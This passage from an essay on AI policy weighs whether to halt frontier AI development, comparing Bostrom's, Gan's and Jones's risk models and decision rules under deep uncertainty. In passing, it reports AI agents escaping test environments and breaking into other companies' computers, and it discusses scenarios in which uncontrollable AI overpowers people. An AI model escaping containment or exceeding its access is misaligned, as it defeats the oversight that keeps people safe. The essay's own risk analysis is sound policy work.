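Gan counts the services that customers lose but not the people who die while cures are delayed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases his argument on those deaths. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive today would otherwise eventually die.

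His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives people more expected years of life if

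(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

This is the break-even probability for a permanent halt with no offsets (r = 1 and b = 0). People lose 1,360 of a possible 1,400 years under the halt, so q is 0.97. The result depends heavily on how long people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Launching now and never launching are not the only options, so Bostrom next lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting costs lives, because about 2.5 percent of people die each year at the death rate in his model. If the risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate s, the best waiting time in years is

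t = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once.

With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is longest when safety research is neither very fast nor very slow. If research removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch immediately, because waiting lowers the risk too little. At 10 percent a year, they should wait about nine years and launch when the risk has fallen to 19 percent. At 50 percent a year, they should wait about four years, because the research soon removes most of the risk.

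Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of those extra centuries. In the nine-year example, a discount rate of 3 percent a year lengthens the wait to about eleven years. Reluctance to gamble with one's remaining years also lengthens it, while a better quality of life after the launch shortens it.

The best waiting time also differs from person to person. In the same example, the formula gives a wait of almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left to live, and no wait for someone with five. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

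In a further model, safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study it and use it to help with the research. Bostrom assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of the cases he tries, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely. This wait counts as a halt in development only if the developer also stops making the system more capable.

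He also lets developers use safety tests to decide when to launch. They start out knowing only that the risk is somewhere from 1 to 99 percent, and they run a new test each time safety work has cut the danger by another fifth. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance. Even with these tests, developers can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

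Gan's model gives only limited support for a late pause. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, the best time to start a 12-month pause is the very beginning. If research becomes three times as productive along the way and half the early knowledge goes out of date, the best start is around month nine. Starting then instead of at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent.

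The models also differ in how dangerous it is to wait once a powerful system exists. In Gan's model, such a system is dangerous for as long as it runs, so a late pause can do more harm than good. In Bostrom's equations, an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch. When he tests a case in which near-ready AI doubles everyone's death rate, the best pauses become somewhat shorter. But OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026, so it is hard to assume that a system is harmless until its developer decides to release it.

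### Whose lives count

All of these results count only people alive today, though Bostrom says he may analyze the interests of people not yet born in later work. Leaving them out matters because extinction would also prevent every later generation, while a delay would not.

If people in the nine-year example would give up a tenth of their own expected years to make the launch safer for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years instead of nine. The risk at launch would then fall from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

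Counting only humanity's survival favors a much longer wait. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the other risks to humanity that build up during the wait. The harm from a year's delay is then the chance that something else destroys humanity that year, not the 2.5 percent of people who die of ordinary causes. If that chance is 0.1 percent, the figure Carlsmith uses, and safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining launch risk each year, people should wait about 38 years and launch when the risk is just under 1 percent. Using his own estimates, Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

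In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström attacks the focus on existing people as a strange choice for Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make philosophers take the far future seriously. He calls Bostrom's explanation of that focus "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as merely the result of a calculation.

Häggström also thinks the models measure the wrong thing even for people alive today. They add up years and quality of life, while many people care about what happens after they die. He guesses that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. His third objection is that the paper does not mention consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

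Bostrom replied to similar objections in an online discussion of the paper, saying that he does not endorse counting only existing people as the correct view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated morality, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and that several of his earlier papers worked out the opposite view. The paper does discuss people's concern for others, and suggests that wishes to protect children and to save aging parents may roughly cancel. But as Häggström points out, this concern still covers only people alive now.

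The defense is reasonable for a piece of philosophy, but it also means that nobody should use the waiting times to guide policy without accounting for what they leave out. The paper says its models do not imply any particular policy.

Other critics found a problem that arises even if only existing people count. Killing 97 percent of them for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would give an average of 42 years each. That is more than the 40 years they have now, so the simple calculation would count it as an improvement. Bostrom replied that he never meant the calculation to show that a 97 percent risk was acceptable, and that the later models are more cautious. But the later models also average over people, so they too treat a risk to everyone's life like the certain death of some.

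Critics also objected that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom partly allows for this, saying that if researchers were about to slow aging by 90 percent, waiting 50 years for safer AI might make sense because most people would live to see it. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results leave out a possibility that could reverse them.

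### Jones's model: extinction against income

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones shows that people should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption ($250,000 against $40,000), and the ratio rises as people get richer.

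If AI carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, how long people should use it depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, as economists often assume, people should use AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, as many economists think, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, they should stop immediately under either assumption.

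In a second version, Jones replaces the annual risk with a single risk at the moment people adopt AI. If extra income loses value at the faster rate, 10 percent growth justifies a risk of about 5 percent, and even infinite income justifies only 7 percent, because people who are already rich gain little from more money. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent. As in Bostrom's analysis, large risks look attractive here because people would live longer.

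Giving more weight to future generations can make Jones's results either more cautious or less cautious. If AI only raises incomes, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as that weight increases. But in one calculation where AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because later generations would live longer too. That calculation assumes that the only choice is between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If people could wait, make AI safer and still get the longer lives, the case for accepting such a risk would mostly disappear. Jones notes that he leaves out safety research and that it may be best to delay AI until the risk is lower.

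He does not offer the results as predictions or recommendations, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of his work from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. The account also reports his concern that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

### What the models count

The table compares the three models. The last column gives the input that changes each result most in the examples above.

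| Model | Danger of continuing | Cost of halting | Left out of the equations | Most important input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Loss of control, from each month and each advance | Lost and delayed services | Deaths from delayed cures, war, dictatorship, rivals' reactions | How productive safety research is |
| Bostrom | Extinction at launch | Deaths while people wait | Future generations, AI catastrophe before launch, rivals' reactions | Whose lives count |
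| Jones | Extinction, per year of use or all at once | Lost growth and, in one version, shorter lives | Safety research, rivals' reactions | How fast extra income loses its value, unless AI also lengthens lives |

Gan mostly estimates r, the share of the target risk that a halt removes. Bostrom and Jones mostly estimate the benefits that a halt would delay or prevent, which are only part of q. An analyst can't fill in the inequality by combining their numbers, because they measure harm in different units and disagree about whose harm to include.

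None of them estimates b, which depends largely on what rivals do. Bostrom describes how a pause could backfire, for example if a national security exemption moved AI work from civilian to military projects, but his equations don't include any such effect. Gan uses the 12-month deadline in place of a rival.

If that deadline in Gan's equations is changed to six months, with the same ceiling, the opening halt can last only six months, and safety research has to be about 91 percent as productive as assumed, instead of 69 percent. If a rival needs only four months to catch up, the figure is 103 percent, so the policy fails even if research is exactly as productive as assumed. The policy's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether an American lead of four to eight months would stretch to a year during a halt, as the AI Futures Project expects.

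## What remains of the method without probabilities

The net-risk test, p(r − b) > q, gives an answer for any numbers. But nobody has measured the chance of catastrophe from continued development (p), the share of that chance a halt would remove after offsets (r − b), or the danger the halt would add (q). An analyst who can't defend a single figure for each can still use ranges and check whether the test gives the same answer across them.

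### Putting ranges into the test

Suppose an analyst is willing to give only ranges. The analyst puts p between 1 and 50 percent and expects a halt to remove 10 to 60 percent of that risk after offsets, so r − b runs from 0.1 to 0.6. The analyst also expects the halt to add 0.1 to 10 percentage points of risk from other dangers, so q runs from 0.001 to 0.1. These ranges are invented and, if anything, too narrow. They exclude Gan's baseline risk of 75 percent and a one-company halt whose effect rivals cancel entirely.

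At the low end, the halt reduces risk by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. At the high end, it reduces risk by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or 30 points. The risk it adds could be anywhere from a tenth of a point to 10 points. Because these ranges overlap, the test is inconclusive. The halt might lower total risk by as much as 29.9 points or raise it by as much as 9.9.

Finding out exactly how dangerous AI is would not be enough to settle the matter, as the table shows.

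| What the analyst learns | Risk the halt removes (points) | Risk it adds (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.1 to 30 | 0.1 to 10 | None |
| p is exactly 50 percent | 5 to 30 | 0.1 to 10 | None |
| p is exactly 1 percent | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 10 | None |
| r − b is exactly 0.6 | 0.6 to 30 | 0.1 to 10 | None |
| q is exactly 0.1 points | 0.1 to 30 | 0.1 | The halt never raises total risk |
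| p is at least 30 percent and r − b at least 0.4 | 12 to 30 | 0.1 to 10 | The halt lowers total risk |
| p is at least 20 percent and q at most 1 point | 2 to 30 | 0.1 to 1 | The halt lowers total risk |
| p is at most 5 percent and q at least 4 points | 0.1 to 3 | 4 to 10 | The halt raises total risk |

Only q could settle the question by itself, and only if it were at the very bottom of its range. Otherwise the analyst has to narrow two inputs together. People who argue only about p could therefore agree on its value and still not know whether a halt would make anyone safer.

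*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) finds a gap of this kind in the best-known case for a halt, Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The paper breaks the book's central claim into four parts: developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques, it will not share human aims, it will overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure will be final. All four concern p. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty also needs to know that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that it has to come now. According to the paper, the book argues those points far less fully.

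The ranges above describe bounded uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, the analyst could not defend even the ends of the ranges, and the test would be no more useful. Several decision rules exist for such situations, and each can be applied to the choice between halting and continuing.

### Treating unknown outcomes as equally likely

An old rule, called the principle of insufficient reason or of indifference, treats outcomes as equally likely when nobody has a reason to think one likelier than another. If every value in each range is equally likely, p averages 25.5 percent, r − b averages 0.35 and q averages about 5 points. The halt then removes 8.9 points of risk on average and adds about 5, so a government should halt.

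That answer is definite, but it depends on where the analyst happened to end the ranges. If the top value for p were 20 percent instead of 50, the average would be 10.5 percent, the halt would remove only 3.7 points, and the government should continue, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI.

If the analyst assigns every outcome the same probability, the chance of catastrophe depends on how the outcomes are divided. If continued development can end in "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is one-half. If the analyst splits "no catastrophe" into great success, modest success and stagnation, the chance falls to a quarter. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this reasoning the tuxedo fallacy, because it treats the unknown like a casino, where players can know the odds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds that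 the rule creates an illusion of control and does not give special attention to catastrophes.

### Break-even analysis

If the uncertainty is narrow enough, an analyst can do without probabilities and ask whether a measure is worth adopting at every point in the range of possible outcomes. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review under President Obama, gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should adopt it, even if nobody knows where in that range the benefits will fall.

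For a halt, the analyst compares p with the break-even probability, q/(r − b). With the ranges above, the break-even probability runs from 0.001/0.6, or about 0.17 percent, to 0.1/0.1, or 100 percent. Every value of p between 1 and 50 percent lies inside that span, so the analyst can't use break-even analysis to decide either.

The method can decide narrower cases, such as the hypothetical verified international halt, whose break-even probability was about 3 percent. Someone who accepted that figure could support the halt while believing only that p is between 5 and 50 percent. Judging whether p is above 3 percent is much easier than estimating it. But this works only if we assume precise values for the other inputs, and those values need evidence too.

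Sunstein accepts that break-even analysis fails when a technology's costs and benefits could each range from nothing to enormous. His example includes human extinction among the possible costs and seems to fit frontier AI well.

### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A government that follows it needs only to rank outcomes from better to worse, without assigning them probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the drawback with a choice between an option that yields either 7 or 6 and one that yields either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin takes the first, giving up a chance of 15 to raise the worst outcome from 5 to 6. Defenders of maximin therefore limit it to special cases.

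The political philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, set out three conditions under which it makes sense:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little for anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options could have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Rawls thought the rule worked best when all three conditions held to a high degree, and he did not recommend it as a general way to decide.

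In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the odds. Most people would choose the second, because an extra $50 isn't worth an unknown chance of being shot. Gardiner also requires that the threats be realistic, so that nobody can invoke the principle by inventing a catastrophe. He thinks climate change meets all the conditions, since its damage might be catastrophic and the cost of limiting emissions, though large, is manageable.

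*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about precaution, even in the environmental cases he had in mind, and offers a few practices from navigation as a better match. Greg Bognar, another philosopher, argued that treating all outcomes as equally likely and picking the option with the best average result leads to the same conclusions wherever Gardiner's principle applies, and can also decide cases that the principle does not cover. If he is right, the principle is unnecessary, but his alternative has the weaknesses of the equal-probability rule.

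Sunstein supports maximin within limits. One objection he raises is that Rawls's conditions make it trivial. If a society can remove a possible catastrophe while giving up almost nothing it cares about, it should obviously do so, but few real disputes are that easy. He therefore asks how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad ones, and what a society loses by avoiding it. Suppose one option could turn out at 10 or −5 and another at 15 or −6. If the difference between −5 and −6 matters little, a sensible person might well take the second option. If that difference is between life and death, maximin looks much better. To reason this way, a regulator has to know roughly how far apart the outcomes are, but doesn't need probabilities.

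He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's, when neither option offers hugely greater gains, and when following the rule does not involve extremely large losses. A society that ignored those limits might spend everything it had on preventing one of a thousand catastrophes of unknown probability and have nothing left for a serious danger with a 90 percent chance of happening.

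Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst outcomes would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. But he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he includes AI among his examples. Such measures could range from compulsory testing to a worldwide halt, so his conclusion doesn't settle whether to halt AI development.

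### When both options can end the same way

Under maximin, a government should halt AI development if the worst outcome of continuing is extinction and the worst outcome of halting is less bad, such as a long dictatorship. This holds however unlikely extinction is.

But a halt can also end in extinction, if it collapses into a race or a hidden project builds the dangerous system anyway. Both options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. This is true even if the halt makes extinction ten times less likely, or more likely, because maximin doesn't take likelihood into account. An analyst who compares the chances of extinction to break the tie is applying the net-risk test again, without the probabilities it requires.

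Phillips-Robins sees the same problem in ordinary policy. No available measure rules out the worst possible pandemic, so maximin does not help a policymaker choose among the measures.

Gardiner's demand that threats be realistic might break the tie if an analyst could dismiss extinction as far-fetched under a halt but not under continued development. That would be hard for a halt by one company, whose rivals would carry on, and easier for a global halt with reliable inspections. But calling a threat unrealistic is itself a judgment about its probability. Phillips-Robins argues that officials can't set a threshold for realistic threats without numbers, because the right threshold differs from hazard to hazard. He suggests that a 0.01 percent chance of a nuclear plant accident might be acceptable, while a 0.001 percent chance that a new pathogen escapes from a laboratory might not be. If officials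 have numbers good enough to set thresholds, he thinks, they may as well use them to compare costs and benefits.

### Does anyone care little for the gains?

Rawls's condition about gains is as much of a problem for the method as the shared worst outcome. Bostrom argues that forgoing superintelligence is not a risk-free baseline, because everyone alive today would still die. In his view, the minimum that a halt guarantees is far from acceptable, and the possible gains above it are immense.

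Some scholars defend precaution by arguing that extinction is an infinite loss, so any probability of it, however small, outweighs any finite benefit. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) are not convinced that AI's risks are "more infinite" than its benefits, since a powerful AI in the right hands might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

Supporters of a halt can answer that they want to postpone the gains, not give them up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt that would last until development could go ahead without the risks of catastrophe, and people would keep their present, safe uses of AI. This is a fair reply to Bostrom's comparison between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and waiting some years is often the best choice in his own models. The reply is weaker for someone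 who will die in those years or who expects the halt to become permanent.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently. On his reading, a person can value the gains and still satisfy the condition if some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Someone might badly want cures for cancer and still hold that no number of cured patients could compensate for human extinction. Bostrom assumes the opposite in his calculation, where enough extra years of life can justify some chance of everyone's death. More research on AI can't resolve that disagreement, since the two sides could agree on every forecast.

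### Maximax and regret

Under maximax, a government chooses the option with the best possible outcome and ignores all worse outcomes. The best outcome of continuing is probably safe superintelligence within a few years. A halt would at best delay that outcome, so maximax favors continuing unless the extra time would let people build something better. Few people would rely on this rule alone for a decision that puts humanity at risk.

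Sunstein sees a use for the method where two options have roughly equivalent downsides and one has a far better upside. But two options can share a worst outcome without having equal downsides. A person could die driving to work or serving in the infantry, but would still rather drive because death is less likely. So even if extinction is the worst outcome with or without a halt, an opponent of halting can't conclude from this that only the upside should count.

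Phillips-Robins quotes the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, who consider maximin and maximax equally rational under deep uncertainty and the choice between them arbitrary. If they are right, someone who uses either rule to argue for halting or continuing has chosen it mostly by temperament.

Minimax regret is a compromise between caution and hope. The regret of an option is how much better the alternative would have turned out, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smaller. In Hansson's example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, iron acetate might save a dying lake but would harm animals that drink the water. The worst possible result is to add the chemical and lose the lake anyway, so under maximin people should do nothing. But if they do nothing, they may lose a lake they could have saved, and they would regret that more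 than harming the animals needlessly. Under minimax regret, they should therefore add the chemical.

With the ranges used earlier, minimax regret favors a halt. A government that continued could end up with total risk at most 29.9 points higher than if it had halted, while a government that halted could end up with total risk at most 9.9 points higher than if it had continued. The rule needs no probabilities within the ranges, but its answer again depends completely on their ends, the most extreme values that someone is prepared to defend. If p could be no higher than 15 percent, a halt could remove at most 9 points of risk, the largest regret of continuing would fall to 8.9 points, and the rule would favor continuing.

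### Putting off the decision

When data are lacking, the 2003 version of Circular A-4 lets American agencies consider deferring a decision while they study the matter further. The circular also warns that delay has costs. Sunstein points out that an agency that lacks the information to decide usually also lacks the information to calculate what waiting would cost.

A government that defers its decision on frontier AI must still choose whether to let companies keep training more capable models while it studies the question or to halt the training in the meantime. Both sides can therefore advise waiting until we know more, and the question is which temporary choice would be easier to correct.

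Barrett and colleagues note that a country that signed a halt treaty could later withdraw and resume development, while a country that did not sign could do so later. In their analysis, wrongly refusing to sign leads to extinction, whereas a country that wrongly halts loses the benefits of AI and perhaps its position relative to countries that continue. On this account, halting is the safer temporary choice because no country could sign a treaty after extinction. But the account follows Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and it does not list extinction among the possible consequences of a halt. Withdrawing from a treaty also would not necessarily restore the lead a country had lost.

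Gan's model suggests that waiting for the right moment to pause could be hard. In the version where safety research becomes more productive as AI advances, a government has a good reason to delay its pause. If it wants to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 14 percent in any month, a far looser limit than the one in Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause must start between 13.5 and 15.8 months into the 18-month period. An immediate pause would have to last 23.5 months, almost twice the delay that the model allows. Under the main scenario's stricter limit, no starting date works. These figures depend on Gan's inputs, but an official could easily miss a window of just over two months.

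Two proposals try to make it safer to defer a halt by preparing for one without ordering it. One, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is for governments to build an "off switch", the ability to monitor frontier development and stop it if necessary. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), countries could do this before they agreed that a halt was needed, because hardly anyone objects to being able to stop a dangerous technology. A disaster that people recognized as a warning might then persuade governments to use the switch.

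Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier development would be bad policy, but they also want governments to prepare. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on expertise, access to information and legal powers, because these take years to build. They prefer to let development continue in the meantime because of what they admit is a rough rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. This rule has real historical evidence behind it, but that evidence could never include a technology that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to record it.

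Preparation would make a later decision better informed and easier to carry out, but a government would still have to decide what to do until then. If a catastrophe could come before the off switch was ready, a government that let development continue would be taking the risk that it came first.

### Does deep uncertainty exist?

Phillips-Robins thinks officials don't need rules like these, because they always have probabilities. Drawing on the economist Milton Friedman, he calls deep uncertainty "an incoherent concept in practical policymaking". People take the New York subway to work even if they claim that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack there tomorrow. If they thought an attack at all likely, they would stay at home. So they act as if they had assigned it a very low probability, and we can treat them as if they had.

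The same reasoning applies to governments, since doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a government accepted the figures behind the invented halt with a break-even probability of 10 percent and wanted only to lower total risk. If it let development continue, it would be acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 10 percent, even if no official had ever mentioned a number. Phillips-Robins would rather have officials state their estimates openly and improve them as they learn.

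The standard reply, from the political theorist Jon Elster, is that a political scientist could be pressed into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would consider acting on it. Sunstein agrees. From the way his two Labradors react to cars, strangers and odd noises, he says, an observer could work out what probabilities they assign to danger, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King go further. They argue that people mislead themselves when they discuss catastrophes such as nuclear annihilation or rule by robots in terms of probabilities, and can discuss them only through stories.

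Phillips-Robins accepts that people reason badly about probabilities, but he argues that the same biases affect rules of thumb such as maximin, so abandoning numbers doesn't remove the errors. Despite his attack on deep uncertainty, he also partly distrusts numbers. When he wrote in 2022, climate scientists gave a 5 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the probabilities above five degrees follow a bell curve, warming of more than about six degrees is very unlikely. If they fall more slowly, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1 percent. Nobody knows which is right, and the expected damage depends heavily on the answer. This is one reason he wants agencies to defend their choices in words as well as numbers.

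Elster and Sunstein have the stronger argument on the narrow question. An implied probability can't be a reason for a government's decision, because no one can work it out until the government has decided or at least knows which way it leans. But Phillips-Robins is right that stating numbers can expose confused reasoning. Suppose an official puts p at 30 percent, thinks a halt would remove half of that after offsets, expects it to add 2 points of other danger, and still opposes it. By the official's own figures, the halt would lower total risk by 13 points. Either the official doesn't believe one of the figures or has some other objection, and colleagues can ask which it is.

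In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Sunstein considers pure deep uncertainty rare, because regulators can usually name at least a range, and Phillips-Robins doesn't expect precise estimates. But for a halt, a range is useful only if it lies entirely on one side of the break-even point.

### What recent work on frontier AI offers

Specialists in managing frontier AI risks have not settled on a method either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) considers cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly. The paper contrasts AI with aviation, where American rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight hours. AI companies mostly base their limits on what a model can do without safeguards, which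 shows that a harm is possible but not how likely it is. The paper lists as an open problem which methods can support trade-offs when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to measure. Its examples are mainly decisions to release a model, which are simpler than a decision to halt a whole field.

Even a range depends on someone having listed the right outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can conceive of every relevant event for frontier AI, whereas people who assess a new drug usually know what kinds of harm to look for. Barrett and colleagues met this problem when they tested their method on the case for a halt treaty. They could describe today's AI systems and international politics reasonably well, but could describe a future superintelligence only by making assumptions about it. A head of government usually relies on experts with a proven record on similar systems,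 and no one has that experience with superintelligence.

One way to handle unlisted outcomes is to make an explicit assumption about them. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) considers a choice between a well-understood option and one that may bring nasty surprises. In one version of its model, precaution is justified if the safe option's advantage after a surprise, multiplied by the weight the chooser gives to surprises, exceeds what the safe option gives up in the listed outcomes. If continuing looked 5 units better than halting across the listed outcomes, and surprises had a weight of 0.1, halting would have to be more than 50 units better after a surprise. The formula shows what a supporter of precaution has to believe, but it can't show that the belief is true or that halting is the option with fewer surprises.

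Robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, seems more promising. Planners test each option against many possible futures to see where it fails, rather than looking for the option with the best expected result. Ziosi and colleagues describe the method as largely untested for frontier AI, but a small version is easy to try on the ranges for p, r − b and q. Taking only the lowest and highest value of each gives eight possible futures. The halt lowers total risk in four, raises it in three and makes no difference in one.

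Counting futures this way would bring back the equal-probability rule, so the score of four to three means little. The more useful result is that the halt adds the full 10 points of new danger in all three failures. If its designers could limit the new danger to 4 points, the halt would raise total risk only in the two futures where the chance of catastrophe was 1 percent to begin with.

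## Whether ignorance on both sides cancels out

Nobody can put a defensible number on the danger of continuing AI development or on the danger of halting it. Some people conclude that the two unknowns cancel out, so that fear of catastrophe gives no reason to halt. Their argument has four steps:

1. An option is intolerable if it carries a risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify.
2. Continuing AI development carries such a risk, because people could lose control of AI.
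3. A halt carries such a risk too, because it could lead to a permanent dictatorship, a great-power war or a reckless race once it ends.
4. A government would therefore have to reject both options, and since it must choose one of them, the rule gives it no guidance.

A slowdown is no way out, since it carries some of both dangers.

### Sunstein's paralysis argument

The reasoning comes from the debate over environmental regulation. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein used it to argue that strong versions of the principle lead to no decision at all, because strict regulation, inaction and everything in between all create some risk to health or the environment. Nuclear power is one of his examples. Strong precaution rules out both keeping reactors running, which risks an accident, and closing them, after which a country may burn more coal, as Germany did.

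The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists issued in 1998, is a strong version of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautions even where science has not established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Under this rule, an AI company would have to prove that its next model was safe. But a halt is also a proposal that might end in disaster, and its supporters could not prove that it would never start a war any more than the company could prove its model safe.

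The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weaker version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers such versions sensible. They remove one bad excuse for inaction without forbidding anything, so they cause no paralysis. But they don't settle the dispute over a halt either, because a government that may act on an unproven danger from AI should also take an unproven danger from a halt seriously.

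Many people think strong precaution points clearly one way, even if it in fact forbids everything. Sunstein argues that this is because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect how likely a harm is and overlook the side effects of regulation. Someone thinking about AI may picture a machine out of control but not the patient whom a later model would have cured. People who fear a Chinese lead can make the opposite mistake if they forget that American developers could also lose control of their AI.

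Defenders of precaution reply that the two sides are rarely equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* argues, for example, that drilling offshore oil wells risks catastrophic and irreversible harm, while saving energy to avoid drilling them carries no appreciable risk. The example is weaker than it looks, since deaths rose on very hot days when Japan's government urged people to save electricity. The general point still stands, because one option can be riskier than the other even when both carry risk.

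It is hard to tell without numbers whether halting AI development is riskier than continuing it. People might compare how plausible, severe and reversible the dangers on each side are, and how easy they are to learn from and to reduce by other means.

### Is one danger more plausible?

An analyst might take more seriously the danger that needs fewer things to go wrong. Continued development ends in catastrophe only if developers build AI far more capable than people, its aims conflict with ours, and nobody can stop it. A halt ends in worldwide dictatorship only if democracies stop, an authoritarian state carries on and overtakes them, its AI obeys it, and that AI is powerful enough to subdue everyone else.

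Counting the steps in a story proves little about its probability, though. Two steps with a 50 percent chance each give a 25 percent chance overall, while five steps with a 90 percent chance each give 59 percent. Anyone can also make a story look longer by splitting its steps into smaller ones.

Evidence is a better guide, but both stories have some evidence for their early steps and none for their last. AI agents have escaped from tests and broken into other companies' computers, but no AI has overpowered a society. The Soviet Union secretly kept making biological weapons after signing a treaty banning them, but no state has used AI to dominate the world.

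Better evidence may not come in time. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 percent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he says he is not claiming precision. The figure reflects several basic disputes that he doesn't expect anyone to resolve until it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now. But if "50 percent" mainly means that the disputes are open, it relies on the equal-probability rule and shares that rule's weaknesses.

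One comparison is more reliable. Leaving aside the danger from existing models, AI can cause a catastrophe after a halt only if somebody resumes development, openly or in secret. Suppose the chance of that is 50 percent. Then a halt makes an AI catastrophe more likely only if resumed development is more than twice as dangerous as uninterrupted development. If uninterrupted development carries a risk of catastrophe above 50 percent, a halt can't make one more likely, because no risk can exceed 100 percent.

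This reasoning supports a lasting halt much more than a short one. Developers are supposed to resume after a short halt, so its value depends on whether they are safer when they do. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel raised this problem in September 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel asked "Pause to do what?" and argued that stopping could make an AI takeover more likely.

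Comparing plausibility means comparing probabilities, even if nobody states them. The point about resumption applies only to catastrophes that AI causes, since a war over enforcing the halt could happen without anyone resuming development.

### Is extinction in a class of its own?

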